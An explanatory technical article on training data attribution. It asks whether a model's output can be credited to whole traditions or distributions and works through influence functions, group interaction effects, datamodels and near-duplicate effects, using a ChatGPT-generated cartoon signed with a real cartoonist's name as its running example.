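# Attributing model outputs to whole traditions and distributions rather than single examples

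## What would it mean to credit a tradition for a model's output?

Training data attribution means estimating how much a machine-learning model's output depends on particular parts of its training data, the texts, images or other items it learned from. Most methods score one item at a time, such as a photograph or a web page. But people often want to credit something more diffuse, such as an artistic style, the writing of an online community or a region's visual culture. These reach a model through thousands of works from many sources, where a source is any person, archive or site that contributed a set of works. A tradition is a group of many sources that share material and conventions, with no sharp boundary around the group.

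A cartoon from August 2026 shows the difficulty. After the singer Dolly Parton and the actor Tim Curry both died that month, a Parton fan asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" of the pair. The resulting picture, which showed them entering heaven arm in arm, went viral. It had BLOPER written in the corner, the pen name of the New Yorker cartoonist Brendan Loper, who had not drawn it. *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (TechSpot, 2026), citing an investigation by Nieman Lab, reports that strangers wrote to Loper to ask whether the cartoon was his. "My name is my name," Loper said, a remark also reported in *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics* (Landymore, 2026).

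The scene was new, so the picture can hardly be a copy of any one drawing. Loper is one candidate for credit. Nieman Lab found the signatures of more than 15 New Yorker cartoonists on ChatGPT's images, and the passage quoted in The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) lists Liza Donnelly and Ellis Rosen alongside older names such as George Booth and Saul Steinberg. OpenAI declined to explain how its models might have taken in the signatures. Curry's costume comes from *The Rocky Horror Picture Show*, and Parton's face presumably comes from many photographs.

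### How a model depends on its data

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that are set during training. A training example is one item of the data, such as a passage of text or an image with its caption. For each small batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. It then computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and shifts the parameters a little in the opposite direction. The program repeats these steps many times.

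After training, the parameters remain, and every training example has adjusted them. A language model uses them to predict the next fragment of text, again and again. A diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Neither procedure looks up training examples, so there is no log of examples to consult afterwards.

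The reference test is therefore to train again without the example and see what changes. The model that the same procedure would have produced from the reduced data is the counterfactual model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the effect of an example z as a subtraction:

effect of z = m(model trained on all the data) − m(model trained on all the data except z)

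Here m is the target function, the quantity whose change we want to measure, such as the model's loss on one particular output. The formula gives the leave-one-out effect when z is a single example and the leave-one-group-out effect when z is a set of examples.

With a small enough model, anyone can measure an example's influence by removing it and refitting. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives an old example from statistics, in which a straight line is fitted to points along y = 2x. Adding one stray point at x = 5, y = 1.2 shifts the line so far that it predicts all of the points poorly, and removing that point shifts it back. But testing every example in a data set of n takes n refits, and for a modern model each refit is a full training run. Scoring groups of examples reduces the number of runs but not the computation each run needs.

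Many methods therefore estimate the effect without retraining. The best known, the influence function, treats each example as having an adjustable weight in the training loss. It uses the gradients and curvature of the loss to calculate how the parameters would begin to change as that weight is reduced, then extrapolates linearly to a weight of zero. The textbook derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training finds it. Large neural networks do not meet that condition, though researchers have applied influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters.

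### Three meanings of "where did this come from?"

Sometimes people who ask where a picture came from want to know what it resembles. A program can answer by converting the picture and every training image into lists of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists, and ranking the training images by closeness. This takes little compute, but it does not identify what caused the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a retrieval method of this kind for text and labels it "Similarity not causation." *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) goes further and does not examine the model at all, so a given picture gets the same answer whichever model produced it, as long as the training images are the same. The paper defends this approach on the grounds that its scores stayed consistent across different architectures and training regimes,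 and that people can also often tell which images inspired a picture without knowing how the generator works.

That defence has some merit. When *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) compared ways of linking images to clusters of training data, plain visual similarity held up well against a method that follows the generation process. Similarity is often a decent guide to which data caused an output, but relying on it is still guessing. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) gives a way to test the guess, by checking whether the behaviour changes once the model can no longer learn from the data in question.

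That check belongs to a different question, namely what the model would have produced without some of its training data. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, work it out for groups of images. An image generator rarely makes the same picture twice, so comparing fresh pictures from the two models would tell little. They hold one generated picture fixed and compare how well each model accounts for it:

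score of a group = ELBO(picture, full model) − ELBO(picture, model trained without the group)

ELBO, the evidence lower bound, is a computable stand-in for the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the picture. A positive score means that the picture has a higher ELBO under the model trained with the group than under the one trained without it. In the experiments, similarity could be competitive at ranking the leading groups but was usually worse at identifying the most important one. An output can also resemble an artist's work without depending on it. MIT News' *Does generative AI actually copy artists?* summarizes work by David Gifford and Zheng Dai in which image models reproduced an artist's style even though the artist's work was missing from the training data.

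An artist may be asking a broader question about what would exist if these works had never been made. Retraining a model without the works can't answer it. Deleting a cartoonist's files doesn't remove the drawings by other people who learned from that cartoonist, and nobody has a list of those drawings to delete as well. Murata and colleagues are careful to use "counterfactual" only for comparisons between models trained with and without a group.

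These questions may well have different answers for the Parton cartoon. The signature resembles Loper's, while the drawing resembles the New Yorker's house style. If OpenAI retrained its image generator without Loper's cartoons, the name BLOPER would probably vanish, perhaps replaced by another cartoonist's name, but the drawing might hardly change, because the model could still learn the style from plenty of other New Yorker cartoons. Steinberg began drawing for the magazine in the 1940s, and removing his drawings from the training data might have no measurable effect on this picture. But if he had never drawn, magazine cartooning might look different, and so might the cartoons that the model learned from.

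These are guesses. An outsider cannot run the experiment because commercial services do not disclose what they train on, as *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Why a tradition is not just a large group

In training data attribution, a group is any set of examples that someone chooses to score together. Once the examples are chosen, the leave-one-group-out effect is well defined, even if the grouping is odd.

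A tradition has no clear boundary. Loper's published cartoons in The New Yorker are surely part of the magazine's cartooning tradition, but it is less clear whether to include a cartoon that the magazine rejected and Loper posted online, a parody, or an amateur's imitation on a forum. Someone has to decide, and the decision changes the result. If the boundary is narrow, the imitations stay in the training data when the tradition is removed, and the model can still learn the style from them, so the tradition's effect looks small. A wider boundary captures more of the effect but spreads the credit over people who may never have thought of themselves as belonging together.

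A training image can also belong to several groups. A single Loper drawing belongs with Loper's other work, but also with New Yorker cartoons, captioned gags and ink drawings. Murata and colleagues assume that each training image belongs to exactly one group and leave overlapping groups to later work. Outputs can combine several properties too. In a small experiment in *Concept-TRAK* (2025), the training images showed coloured shapes but never a red triangle, so a model asked for one had to combine what it had learned about red and about triangles. Methods that scored the picture as a whole found training examples for only one of the two properties, while scoring colour and shape separately found examples for both. For the Parton cartoon, a single list of contributors would likewise fail to separate the people behind the faces, the costume, the line work and the signature.

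Researchers can avoid the boundary problem by generating their own data. *From Behavior to Provenance* studies models that make predictions from tables and learn from artificial tasks. Each task has a record of the mechanisms that generated it, so it is known which tasks share a mechanism. But the mechanisms tend to occur together, so finding one of them often among the high-scoring tasks does not prove that it influenced the output. The paper therefore removes the top-scored tasks that share a mechanism and compares the result with removing the same number of random tasks that share it, to test whether the scores add anything to knowing which tasks share the mechanism. Cartoons have no such records, and cartoonists borrow from one another.

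### One cartoon, or a habit of signing cartoons

We can ask why one picture says "BLOPER", or we can ask about a recurring behavior, such as why ChatGPT signs cartoons with real people's names. Wührl and colleagues note that language researchers usually discuss attribution for a specific output, such as matching a claim to its source document. But they say attribution can equally concern whole data sets and broad abilities, as when a model gets better at a task after training on a certain collection. They add that string matching may trace some facts but will not trace stylistic features in creative writing.

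In the formula above, the single picture and the habit differ only in the target function, m. For the picture, m could be the probability that the model gives to those six letters in that corner. For the habit, it could be the share of a thousand generated cartoons that carry some real cartoonist's signature. Removing Loper's drawings from the training data might change the first number a great deal and the second very little, because the model could still learn from many other signed cartoons that a cartoon has a name at the bottom. After Nieman Lab contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT began to show a warning when users asked for New Yorker-style cartoons, but TechSpot reports that it still signed some generic cartoons with real names. It makes more sense to credit a tradition for the habit than for any one picture, since a habit is more likely to depend on what many works have in common.

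### Two training runs on the same data

Many different models could serve as the counterfactual model, because training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that even a tiny difference at the start has this effect. In short training runs, two otherwise identical networks that began with a slight difference in one parameter ended up disagreeing on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions.

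This noise can hide the effect of a single example. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) tested leave-one-out effects on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, using 1,000 pairs of a training image and a test image. The average p-value was 0.761, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so most of the effects could not be distinguished from the variation between runs. Noise also affects results for groups of examples. In the flow-matching study, rankings of training clusters changed with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and the paper concludes that two rankings can disagree without either method having failed.

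Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond by changing what attribution is supposed to estimate. They treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and define the effect of data as the difference between the distribution of outcomes with it and without it. One can measure this difference as a shift in the average, as most earlier work in effect did, as a change in spread, or by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. These measures can rank data differently. In a toy problem with a few data points, removing the point with the largest Wasserstein effect shifted the average prediction only modestly, and less than removing another point did, but it made the retrained models' predictions far less certain. Someone comparing only averages would have overlooked that point.

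With enough runs, retraining can establish that models trained without Loper's drawings would put the name BLOPER on cartoons less often. It cannot establish that this particular cartoon would have lacked the name, because the model that made it was only one of many that the same training process could have produced. The number of runs needed can be large. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 to measure the effects of removing 50 examples one at a time, with a small language model and 1,024 passages of text. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one full model and 50 reduced ones. Models with the same seed started from the same parameters and took the data in matching order to reduce noise.

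## Can the scores of single examples be added up into a score for a group?

Retraining is an especially compute-intensive way to measure a tradition's effect, because each possible boundary of the tradition needs its own training runs. Adding up scores would avoid this. If a group's score were the total of its cartoons' scores, the cartoons could be scored once for any grouping, whether Loper's cartoons, all New Yorker cartoons, or every drawing with a caption.

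With influence functions, a group's score is the sum of its examples' scores. The actual effect of removing the group may not equal that sum, and how much this matters depends on the group's size and how much its members have in common.

### Where the influence function comes from

Write θ for a model's parameters and ℓ(z, θ) for its loss on example z. Training minimises the average loss L(θ) over N examples and arrives at the parameters θ₀. The derivation, which Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, set out in full, begins by giving one example a little extra weight, ε:

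L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise this new total. At ε = 0 they are θ₀. Each example has weight 1/N in the average, so setting ε = −1/N removes z from the total and gives the leave-one-out model.

The next step is to find how the parameters start to move as ε changes. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this holds for every ε:

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

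H θ′(0) + g = 0, so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on z at θ₀, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Removing z barely moves the parameters in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data constrains them there, but it moves them far in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Extrapolating to ε = −1/N gives a predicted shift of (1/N)H⁻¹g.

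The influence function then treats the target function m as a straight line too, multiplying the predicted shift by the gradient of m:

influence of z = (1/N) ∇m(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

This estimates the target after removal minus the target before removal, which reverses the order in the earlier formula. When m is a loss, a positive score means the model does worse without z.

To remove a group, we put the weight ε on all its members at once. The derivation is the same as before, with the sum of the members' gradients in place of g. Nothing else in the formula depends on the group, so the group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Heo and colleagues stress that this additivity follows from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining.

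If the training loss has no extra penalty term, the gradients of all the training examples cancel at θ₀, because θ₀ minimizes the loss. The influence scores of the whole training set therefore add up to zero, so they are not shares of a fixed amount of credit either.

### Crediting a distribution

The same derivative works for a distribution, which may suit a tradition better than a list of works. Let P be the training distribution, which gives every training example equal weight, and let Q be the distribution of interest, perhaps one that gives equal weight to each New Yorker cartoon. Now train on a mixture:

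(1 − ε)P + εQ

The average gradient over P is zero at θ₀, so differentiating leaves only the average gradient over Q, written ḡ:

rate of change of m as ε increases = −∇m(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ḡ

This is −N times the average influence score of the examples in Q. The works in Q do not have to be training examples, because the calculation needs only the model's gradients on them. Works can also belong to the tradition by degrees. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) gives the influence function for any set of weights on the training examples, so an amateur's imitation could count as three tenths of a New Yorker cartoon, though someone would still have to choose that weight.

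First-order theory can therefore assign a score to a whole distribution, but that score is a rate of change. It predicts the effect of having slightly more or slightly less New Yorker cartooning in the training data. The derivation does not guarantee that the rate stays the same all the way to removing every cartoon.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and ten training examples. Six have the value 0, and the four that make up the tradition have the value 1. The loss on each example is half its squared distance from θ, so training sets θ to the mean, 0.4. The target is the same loss on a new work of value 1, which is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. Without the tradition, θ is 0 and the target is 0.5, so removing all four examples raises the target by 0.32.

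The influence scores depend on the gradient of each work in the tradition, which is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and on the Hessian, which is 1. Removing one work should therefore shift the mean by −0.6/10 = −0.06. The target's gradient is also −0.6, so each work scores 0.036. The four scores add up to 0.144, less than half of the true effect.

Both straight-line approximations contribute to the error. The summed shift of −0.24 puts the mean at 0.16, but it actually falls to 0. The target also rises faster as the mean moves further from 1, which a straight line misses. Adding the target's curvature, ½ × 0.24² = 0.029, raises the estimate to 0.173, which is still far too low because the predicted shift is still −0.24.

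A Newton step corrects the shift by dividing by the curvature of the data that remain after the removal, whereas the influence function uses the curvature of the full data. Six of the ten examples remain, so the curvature is 0.6 and the shift is −0.24/0.6 = −0.4, which moves the mean to 0. Putting that value into the exact target gives 0.32. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that a Newton step predicts the new parameters exactly whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here.

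Even perfect scores for single examples could not simply be added up into a score for a group. Removing one of the four works and retraining raises the target by 0.042, and four times that is only 0.169. Removing the four one after another raises it by 0.042, then 0.059, 0.086 and 0.133, which is about 0.32 in total. Although the works are identical, removing the last has about three times the effect of removing the first, because no other copy remains.

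The first-order estimate is very accurate for a small change. Moving 1% of the training mixture's weight to the tradition raises the mean from 0.4 to 0.406. The target falls by 0.00358, close to the predicted 0.0036.

### Koh and colleagues: good rankings, poor sizes

Early evidence on real data was encouraging. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built groups that they expected to make the approximation fail. They trained logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, on five data sets that included hospital records, emails and images of digits. For each data set they built 1,700 groups (slightly fewer for the digits), each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature or formed a cluster, and some were random. Most (1,200) consisted of examples with strongly positive or strongly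 negative influence on a chosen test example.

They then retrained without each group and compared the results with the summed scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. But the sums often got the sizes of the effects badly wrong, usually by understating them. They did not consistently understate the effect for groups whose removal should have lowered the loss on a test example. The sums were therefore accurate enough to show which groups mattered most, but paying contributors in proportion to them would have meant paying the wrong amounts.

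Koh and colleagues could not explain why the rankings were so good. Their theory bounded the error only in special cases, such as removing several copies of one example. They also built a data set of 120 points in which, for some pairs of points, the influence score and the more accurate Newton estimate had opposite signs. They concluded that real data sets must have some helpful property that their theory did not capture.

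One case study by Koh and colleagues bears on how to credit human contributors. It used MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs for which 380 crowdworkers wrote sentences that agreed with a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. Koh and colleagues treated each worker's sentences as a group and measured the group's effect on the model's overall test loss. The summed scores again ranked the groups fairly well, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effects measured by retraining. How many sentences a worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence. Workers who improved the model on some genres of text also tended to make it worse on others, so their ranking depended on which outputs were considered. The model was weak, choosing correctly among three options about half the time, and the pattern may differ in better models.

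A second case study, about sentences that link chemicals to diseases, had a different result. The groups came from automatic labelling rules, and rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. Counting contributions can therefore be a fair proxy for influence in one data set and useless in another.

### Heo and colleagues: groups of similar examples

Heo and colleagues set a harder test in May 2026. They built 50 groups of training examples for each of six combinations of data set and model. Each group contained a randomly chosen example and the 399 others for which the model made the most similar predictions, though groups for one small data set had only 100 examples in total. The models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image classifier. The researchers looked at each group's influence on the average loss on held-out test data.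 Summed influence ranked the groups well on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, but on the harder combinations its correlation with retraining was near zero.

Their remedy is to keep the straight-line estimate of the parameter shift but let the target curve. If uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ for each example and u is the sum of these over the group S, the new score is

score of S = (1/N) ∇mᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_m u

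where H_m is the Hessian of the target. The first part is the familiar sum. The second is an interaction term, which breaks down into a contribution from each pair of examples. A pair contributes a positive amount if both examples push the model in directions that affect the target similarly, and a negative amount if they push in opposite directions. In a classifier, two similar images with the same label tend to be redundant. Two similar images with different labels tend to complement each other, since together they show where one class ends and the other begins.

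In the ten-example model, the interaction term is the 0.029 that came from the target's curvature. Three quarters of it comes from pairs of different works and the rest from each work paired with itself. In the experiments, adding the term gave the best rank correlation for all six combinations, improving on the plain sum by up to 0.67.

The choice of groups probably explains part of why summing worked so well for Koh and colleagues and so badly here. Their groups varied a hundredfold in size, and many had extreme scores by design. Such groups are easier to rank than groups of exactly 400 examples each, where size doesn't help predict the ranking and the scores may be close together.

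The target probably matters as well. Koh and colleagues mostly looked at single test examples, whereas Heo and colleagues averaged the loss over a test set. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that if the target is the training loss, every influence score is zero, because that loss has no slope at the trained parameters. Average test loss resembles training loss, so its slope may be small too, in which case the first-order sum would capture little of the change and curvature would account for most of it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the crowdworker study also used overall test loss and still found good correlations. But that study used logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point, while most of Heo and colleagues' combinations used neural networks. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

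The newer test is more worrying for traditions, because works in a shared style are similar by definition, and the groups we would want to compare, such as two schools of cartooning, may well be similar in size.

### Why adding and removing go wrong in opposite directions

The direction of the error depends on whether we add the works or remove them. Suppose the ten-example model has k works of value 1 alongside its six zeros. The target is then 18/(6 + k)², which falls steeply at first and flattens as k grows. Summed influence follows the tangent to this curve at k = 4, whose slope is −0.036 per work.

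The tangent lies below the curve on both sides. To the left, where we remove works, it predicts a rise of 0.144, but the real rise is 0.32. To the right, it predicts that four more works of value 1 would lower the target by 0.144, but the real fall is 0.088. The model learns less from each additional work than from the one before, and the extreme case is near-duplicates, examples that repeat another almost exactly.

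In Heo and colleagues' formula, going from removal to addition flips the sign of the first-order part but not of the interaction term. For the four works, this gives a rise of 0.173 on removal and a fall of 0.115 on addition, both closer to the truth than the plain sum's 0.144. But correcting only one of the two straight lines does not always help. Removing the six zeros instead lowers the target by 0.18. The plain sum predicts a fall of 0.144, and adding the interaction term worsens the prediction to a fall of 0.115.

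Overstating the value of similar examples has practical costs when developers use influence scores to choose training data. Heo and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. From a pool of about 270,000 instruction-and-answer examples, each method chose 13,534 for each of seven tasks, and the researchers trained the model on each selection. The average scores were:

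| How the examples were chosen | Average score over seven tasks |
|---|---|
| Highest single influence scores | 57.3 |
| At random | 63.0 |
| Influence with the interaction term | 66.9 |

Choosing the individually best examples was worse than choosing at random on six of the seven tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it scored 19.4, against 46.8 for random choice. A smaller experiment with images suggests why. When used to select a few hundred digits out of 5,000, the additive method picked nearly all of them from a few classes, leaving too few examples of the others to train the model. The interaction term, which discounts examples similar to those already chosen, kept the selection about as varied as a random one. Choosing by similarity to the task did better still on GSM8K, at 58.4, but not on average.

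The Llama test measures which examples are useful to add, which is slightly different from measuring which examples an existing output depends on. Heo and colleagues checked their scores against retraining, but only on small models. Still, the sum has the same weakness in both settings, because it counts shared information once for every example that contains it.

### Other corrections

Basu, You and Feizi had earlier corrected the other straight-line approximation, the one for the parameter shift, in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019). In their version, lowering a group's weight raises the weight of everything else to keep the total the same. This is the mixture of distributions described above, with the group's weight reduced to zero. In the ten-example model, this makes a large difference even to the first-order score, which becomes 0.24, because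 a mean changes in proportion to the mixture. The remaining gap of 0.08 comes from the target's curvature.

Basu and colleagues then add a second-order term, which depends on how the curvature of the group's own loss differs from that of the whole data set. In the ten-example model these curvatures are equal, so the term vanishes. In logistic regression on MNIST, the term improved the correlation with retraining, almost always by more than 40% when they removed over 36% of the data. It also helped with small groups if all the examples came from the same class. But in a small neural network, neither the first-order nor the second-order scores correlated significantly with the real effects. Heo and colleagues also found the second-order correction unstable, and it sometimes spoiled the gains from their own correction. They argue that a neural network's parameters may not change smoothly as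 the weight of a group changes.

The Newton step is usually more accurate than influence functions, but it lacks their main attraction. As *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) explains, it needs a new Hessian inversion for each group, and the scores of single examples can no longer be summed to get the group's score. Anyone who changed which examples count as part of a tradition would have to redo the calculation.

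Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out how fast the errors grow in logistic regression with n random examples, d parameters and k removals. For a random group, the error of the Newton step grows roughly as kd/n², and summed influence differs from the Newton step by roughly (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n². With 100 times as many parameters as removals, that difference is about ten times the Newton step's error, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the worst possible group, the bounds also include a term k²/n², so doubling the group can quadruple that part of the error. A tradition is not a random sample, so the worst case may be the better guide. However, the proofs assume that k and d are both much smaller than √n, which is far from true of large neural networks.

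### When the group is all there is

Hu and colleagues give a formula that shows when a sum will fail most badly. It concerns linear regression with c identical copies of an example, and a target that is itself linear in the parameters:

effect of removing all c copies ÷ effect of removing one = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

Here h is the leverage of a single copy, a measure of how strongly it determines the model's prediction for inputs like itself. Each of the ten examples above has a leverage of 0.1. Removing one work of value 1 lowers the mean by 0.067, and removing all four lowers it by 0.4, so the ratio is 6, not 4. The ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1, which happens when the copies are nearly the model's only evidence on some point. So the sum is least reliable for a group that is the model's only source of something, which is where a claim to credit would seem strongest.

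Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which removing two examples together has less effect than removing one of them alone, even though each has a positive effect on its own.

Both effects make it hard to find a tradition by collecting the highest-scoring examples. Similar works can each have a low score even when together they form the most influential group. Hu and colleagues tested an adaptive method that removes the top example, refits the model, recalculates all the scores and repeats. In linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, it found groups with more influence than those found by one-pass ranking. But it can still miss a cluster, because it starts with the highest-scoring single example and never reverses that choice.

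### Datamodels: fitting a sum to many retrained models

Another approach is to estimate the scores by retraining models. Ilyas and colleagues (2022) trained around a million models on random subsets of the data, then used regression to predict each model's output from which examples it was trained on. The resulting linear datamodel has one coefficient per example, and it predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' coefficients. These predictions were surprisingly good.

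Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, explain what the coefficients mean. They use harmonic analysis, which rewrites a complicated function as a sum of simple parts. Here the function takes a list of included examples and returns the model's output, and its parts are a constant, one term for each example, one for each pair, one for each set of three, and so on. If the regression has no penalty, each coefficient equals the average effect of including that example, taken over random subsets of the others. The error of the best datamodel comes entirely from the terms for pairs and larger sets. Saunshi and colleagues estimated this error for 1,000 test examples, and for almost half of them it was under a tenth of the target's mean square. The fit was worst for test examples that the models were unsure about.

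They also show how the sum can fail. Suppose a model gets an output right only if it was trained on more than half of ten related works, and each work has a 90% chance of being in the training data. Removing one work rarely matters, because the training data usually still includes enough of the others. Adding up the average effects of removing each work predicts that removing all ten would lower the chance of a correct output by about 0.07, but the chance would actually fall from nearly 1 to 0. In their analysis, the gap between the group's effect and the sum can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

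Measuring a different target can remove this problem. If the probability follows a smooth S-shaped curve instead of jumping suddenly, one can measure the logarithm of the odds, which keeps changing after the probability has levelled off near 1. That target is exactly additive in Saunshi and colleagues' example. Ilyas and colleagues used a closely related measure, which may be one reason their sums worked so well. The choice of target also accounts for part of the error in the ten-example model. But people who ask about a picture usually want to know whether the model would still have made it, which is a question about the probability.

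Datamodels have a further problem when used to credit a tradition, because a random half of the training data almost always contains about half of any large group. If a tradition consists of 100 works, the chance that a random half leaves out every one of them is about 1 in 10³⁰. Even in a million training runs, every model would almost certainly be trained on some of the tradition, so the datamodel has to extrapolate to predict the output of a model trained on none of it.

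The linear datamodeling score, a popular test of attribution methods, checks whether summed scores correctly rank the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the training data. Hu and colleagues similarly ask whether methods that do well on this test are better or just fit its assumption that effects add up.

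## What happens to the scores when the same material appears many times?

Suppose a language model learns a motif, such as a stock way of opening a ghost story, only if at least 20 of its training documents contain it. If 100 documents contain it, removing any one leaves 99, so the retrained model still learns the motif and each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Removing 80 also has no effect, but removing 81 leaves only 19, and the model doesn't learn the motif at all. The individual scores of zero are correct, even though the model can't learn the motif without the group.

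The methods that need less compute also give scores of zero. An influence function measures how the model's ability changes with a small change in the data, and the ability is flat near 100 documents. A datamodel fails because almost every random half of the data used to fit it contains well over 20 of the documents, which is enough for the model to have the ability.

Image generators may have thresholds of roughly this kind. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images of a style or a face a model needs before it can imitate them. Testing this directly would mean training a series of models with more and more images of the same artist, at an estimated cost of $10 million for an artist with 100,000 images. They instead compared different artists and faces within existing versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image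 generator. For each of the 400 styles or people in a set, they counted the training images, generated 1,000 new images and scored the resemblance. They found that resemblance jumped at between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the subject.

The training data contained about 213,000 images in Van Gogh's style. If the threshold applies to Van Gogh, someone could delete over 99% of those images and the model could still imitate the style. But the method assumes that, with fewer Van Gogh images, the model would imitate him as well as it imitates a less common artist, and that every image of an artist contributes equally to what the model learns. The method also finds a jump by comparing many artists, which does not prove that the model learns any single artist's style in one step.

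### When each copy matters a little

If learning is gradual, each copy keeps some influence, but very little. In the one-parameter model above, removing the only work of value 1 raises the loss on a new work of that value by 0.133. If there are 100 such works, removing one raises the loss by 0.00003, over 4,000 times less. Removing all 100 raises it by 0.498, but the effects of removing each one separately add up to only 0.003.

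Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simfluence* that influence functions divide the credit evenly among redundant examples. When examples are ranked individually, a hundred that teach something essential can therefore all rank below one that teaches something less important but unique. They add that TracIn-Ideal, a method that tracks the loss during training, tends to credit whichever copy the model saw first.

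Their alternative is a simulator that predicts how the loss would develop over a whole training run. An example can multiply the current loss by some factor as well as add to it or subtract from it. If two examples each halve the loss, the first takes it from 100 to 50 and the second from 50 to 25, and swapping their order swaps their contributions. In tests on fine-tuning, which trains a finished language model further on a small data set, the simulator's rankings of final losses correlated with the real ones about twice as well as those of earlier methods. A simulator can also estimate what would happen if a whole group of examples were left out. However, it has to learn from records of earlier runs on the same examples, and developers rarely repeat the main training run of a large language model.

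### Counterfactual memorization

Redundancy also affects a popular measure of memorization. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document x as

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Self-influence, as some researchers call it, is the effect of a document on a model's predictions of that same document, averaged over many random training sets. Zhang and colleagues estimated it using about 2 million documents from each of three collections of web text. For each collection, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of the documents. They measured performance as the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicted correctly from the preceding text.

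The highest scores went to unusual texts. A news report written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a recipe for pork and wonton soup scored 0.58. Two stock-option bulletins that followed the same template with different company names and prices scored about 0.04. In the news collection, about 38,000 documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, documents with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (correlation −0.39).

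The cause is in the second half of the formula, where models trained without x may still have been trained on its copies. Each model was trained on a random quarter of the documents, so the chance that its training set included none of ten particular copies is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The other comparison models, about 94%, were trained on at least one copy, so they may predict x almost as well as the models trained on x itself.

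Tests of whether a model's output repeats its training text show the opposite relationship, in which more copies mean more memorization. In collections with many repeats, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that duplicate counts could predict most of what the models would memorize.

Zhang and colleagues wanted low scores for common material, because they were looking for rare details that a model could only have learned from one document. But this means their measure filters out the common material we need in order to credit a tradition. It also lowers the scores of widely quoted writing. Reuters had more documents in the news collection than any other site but scored low on average, perhaps because other sites carry the same reports. Hot Air, a commentary site that often quotes news articles, also scored low, and the researchers suspected that the quotations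 were part of the reason.

Most of the test articles, which the models had not seen, showed almost no influence from any single training document. The strongest influences came from nearly identical texts, such as the same news report on another website. Measuring influence can therefore find the source of a republished article, but it usually finds no single source for ordinary prose.

### Looking at the whole pattern of influence

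In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of near-duplicates by fine-tuning GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on questions with written answers. They included 1,000 of these records once each and another 100 in five versions, the original and four near-duplicates that each had one token of the answer replaced. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the model, each on a random half of the resulting 1,500 records, and measured how much each record influenced predictions of every other. To see how much a model could reproduce, they compared its answers with the real ones using BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1.

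| Average result | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap with the real answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence ÷ second-largest influence | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Compared with other records, those with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence, but the model reproduced their wording about five times as well. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model repeated most of the original answer almost word for word, though with the wrong inventor and date. Using self-influence to predict which answers the model was likely to reproduce would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

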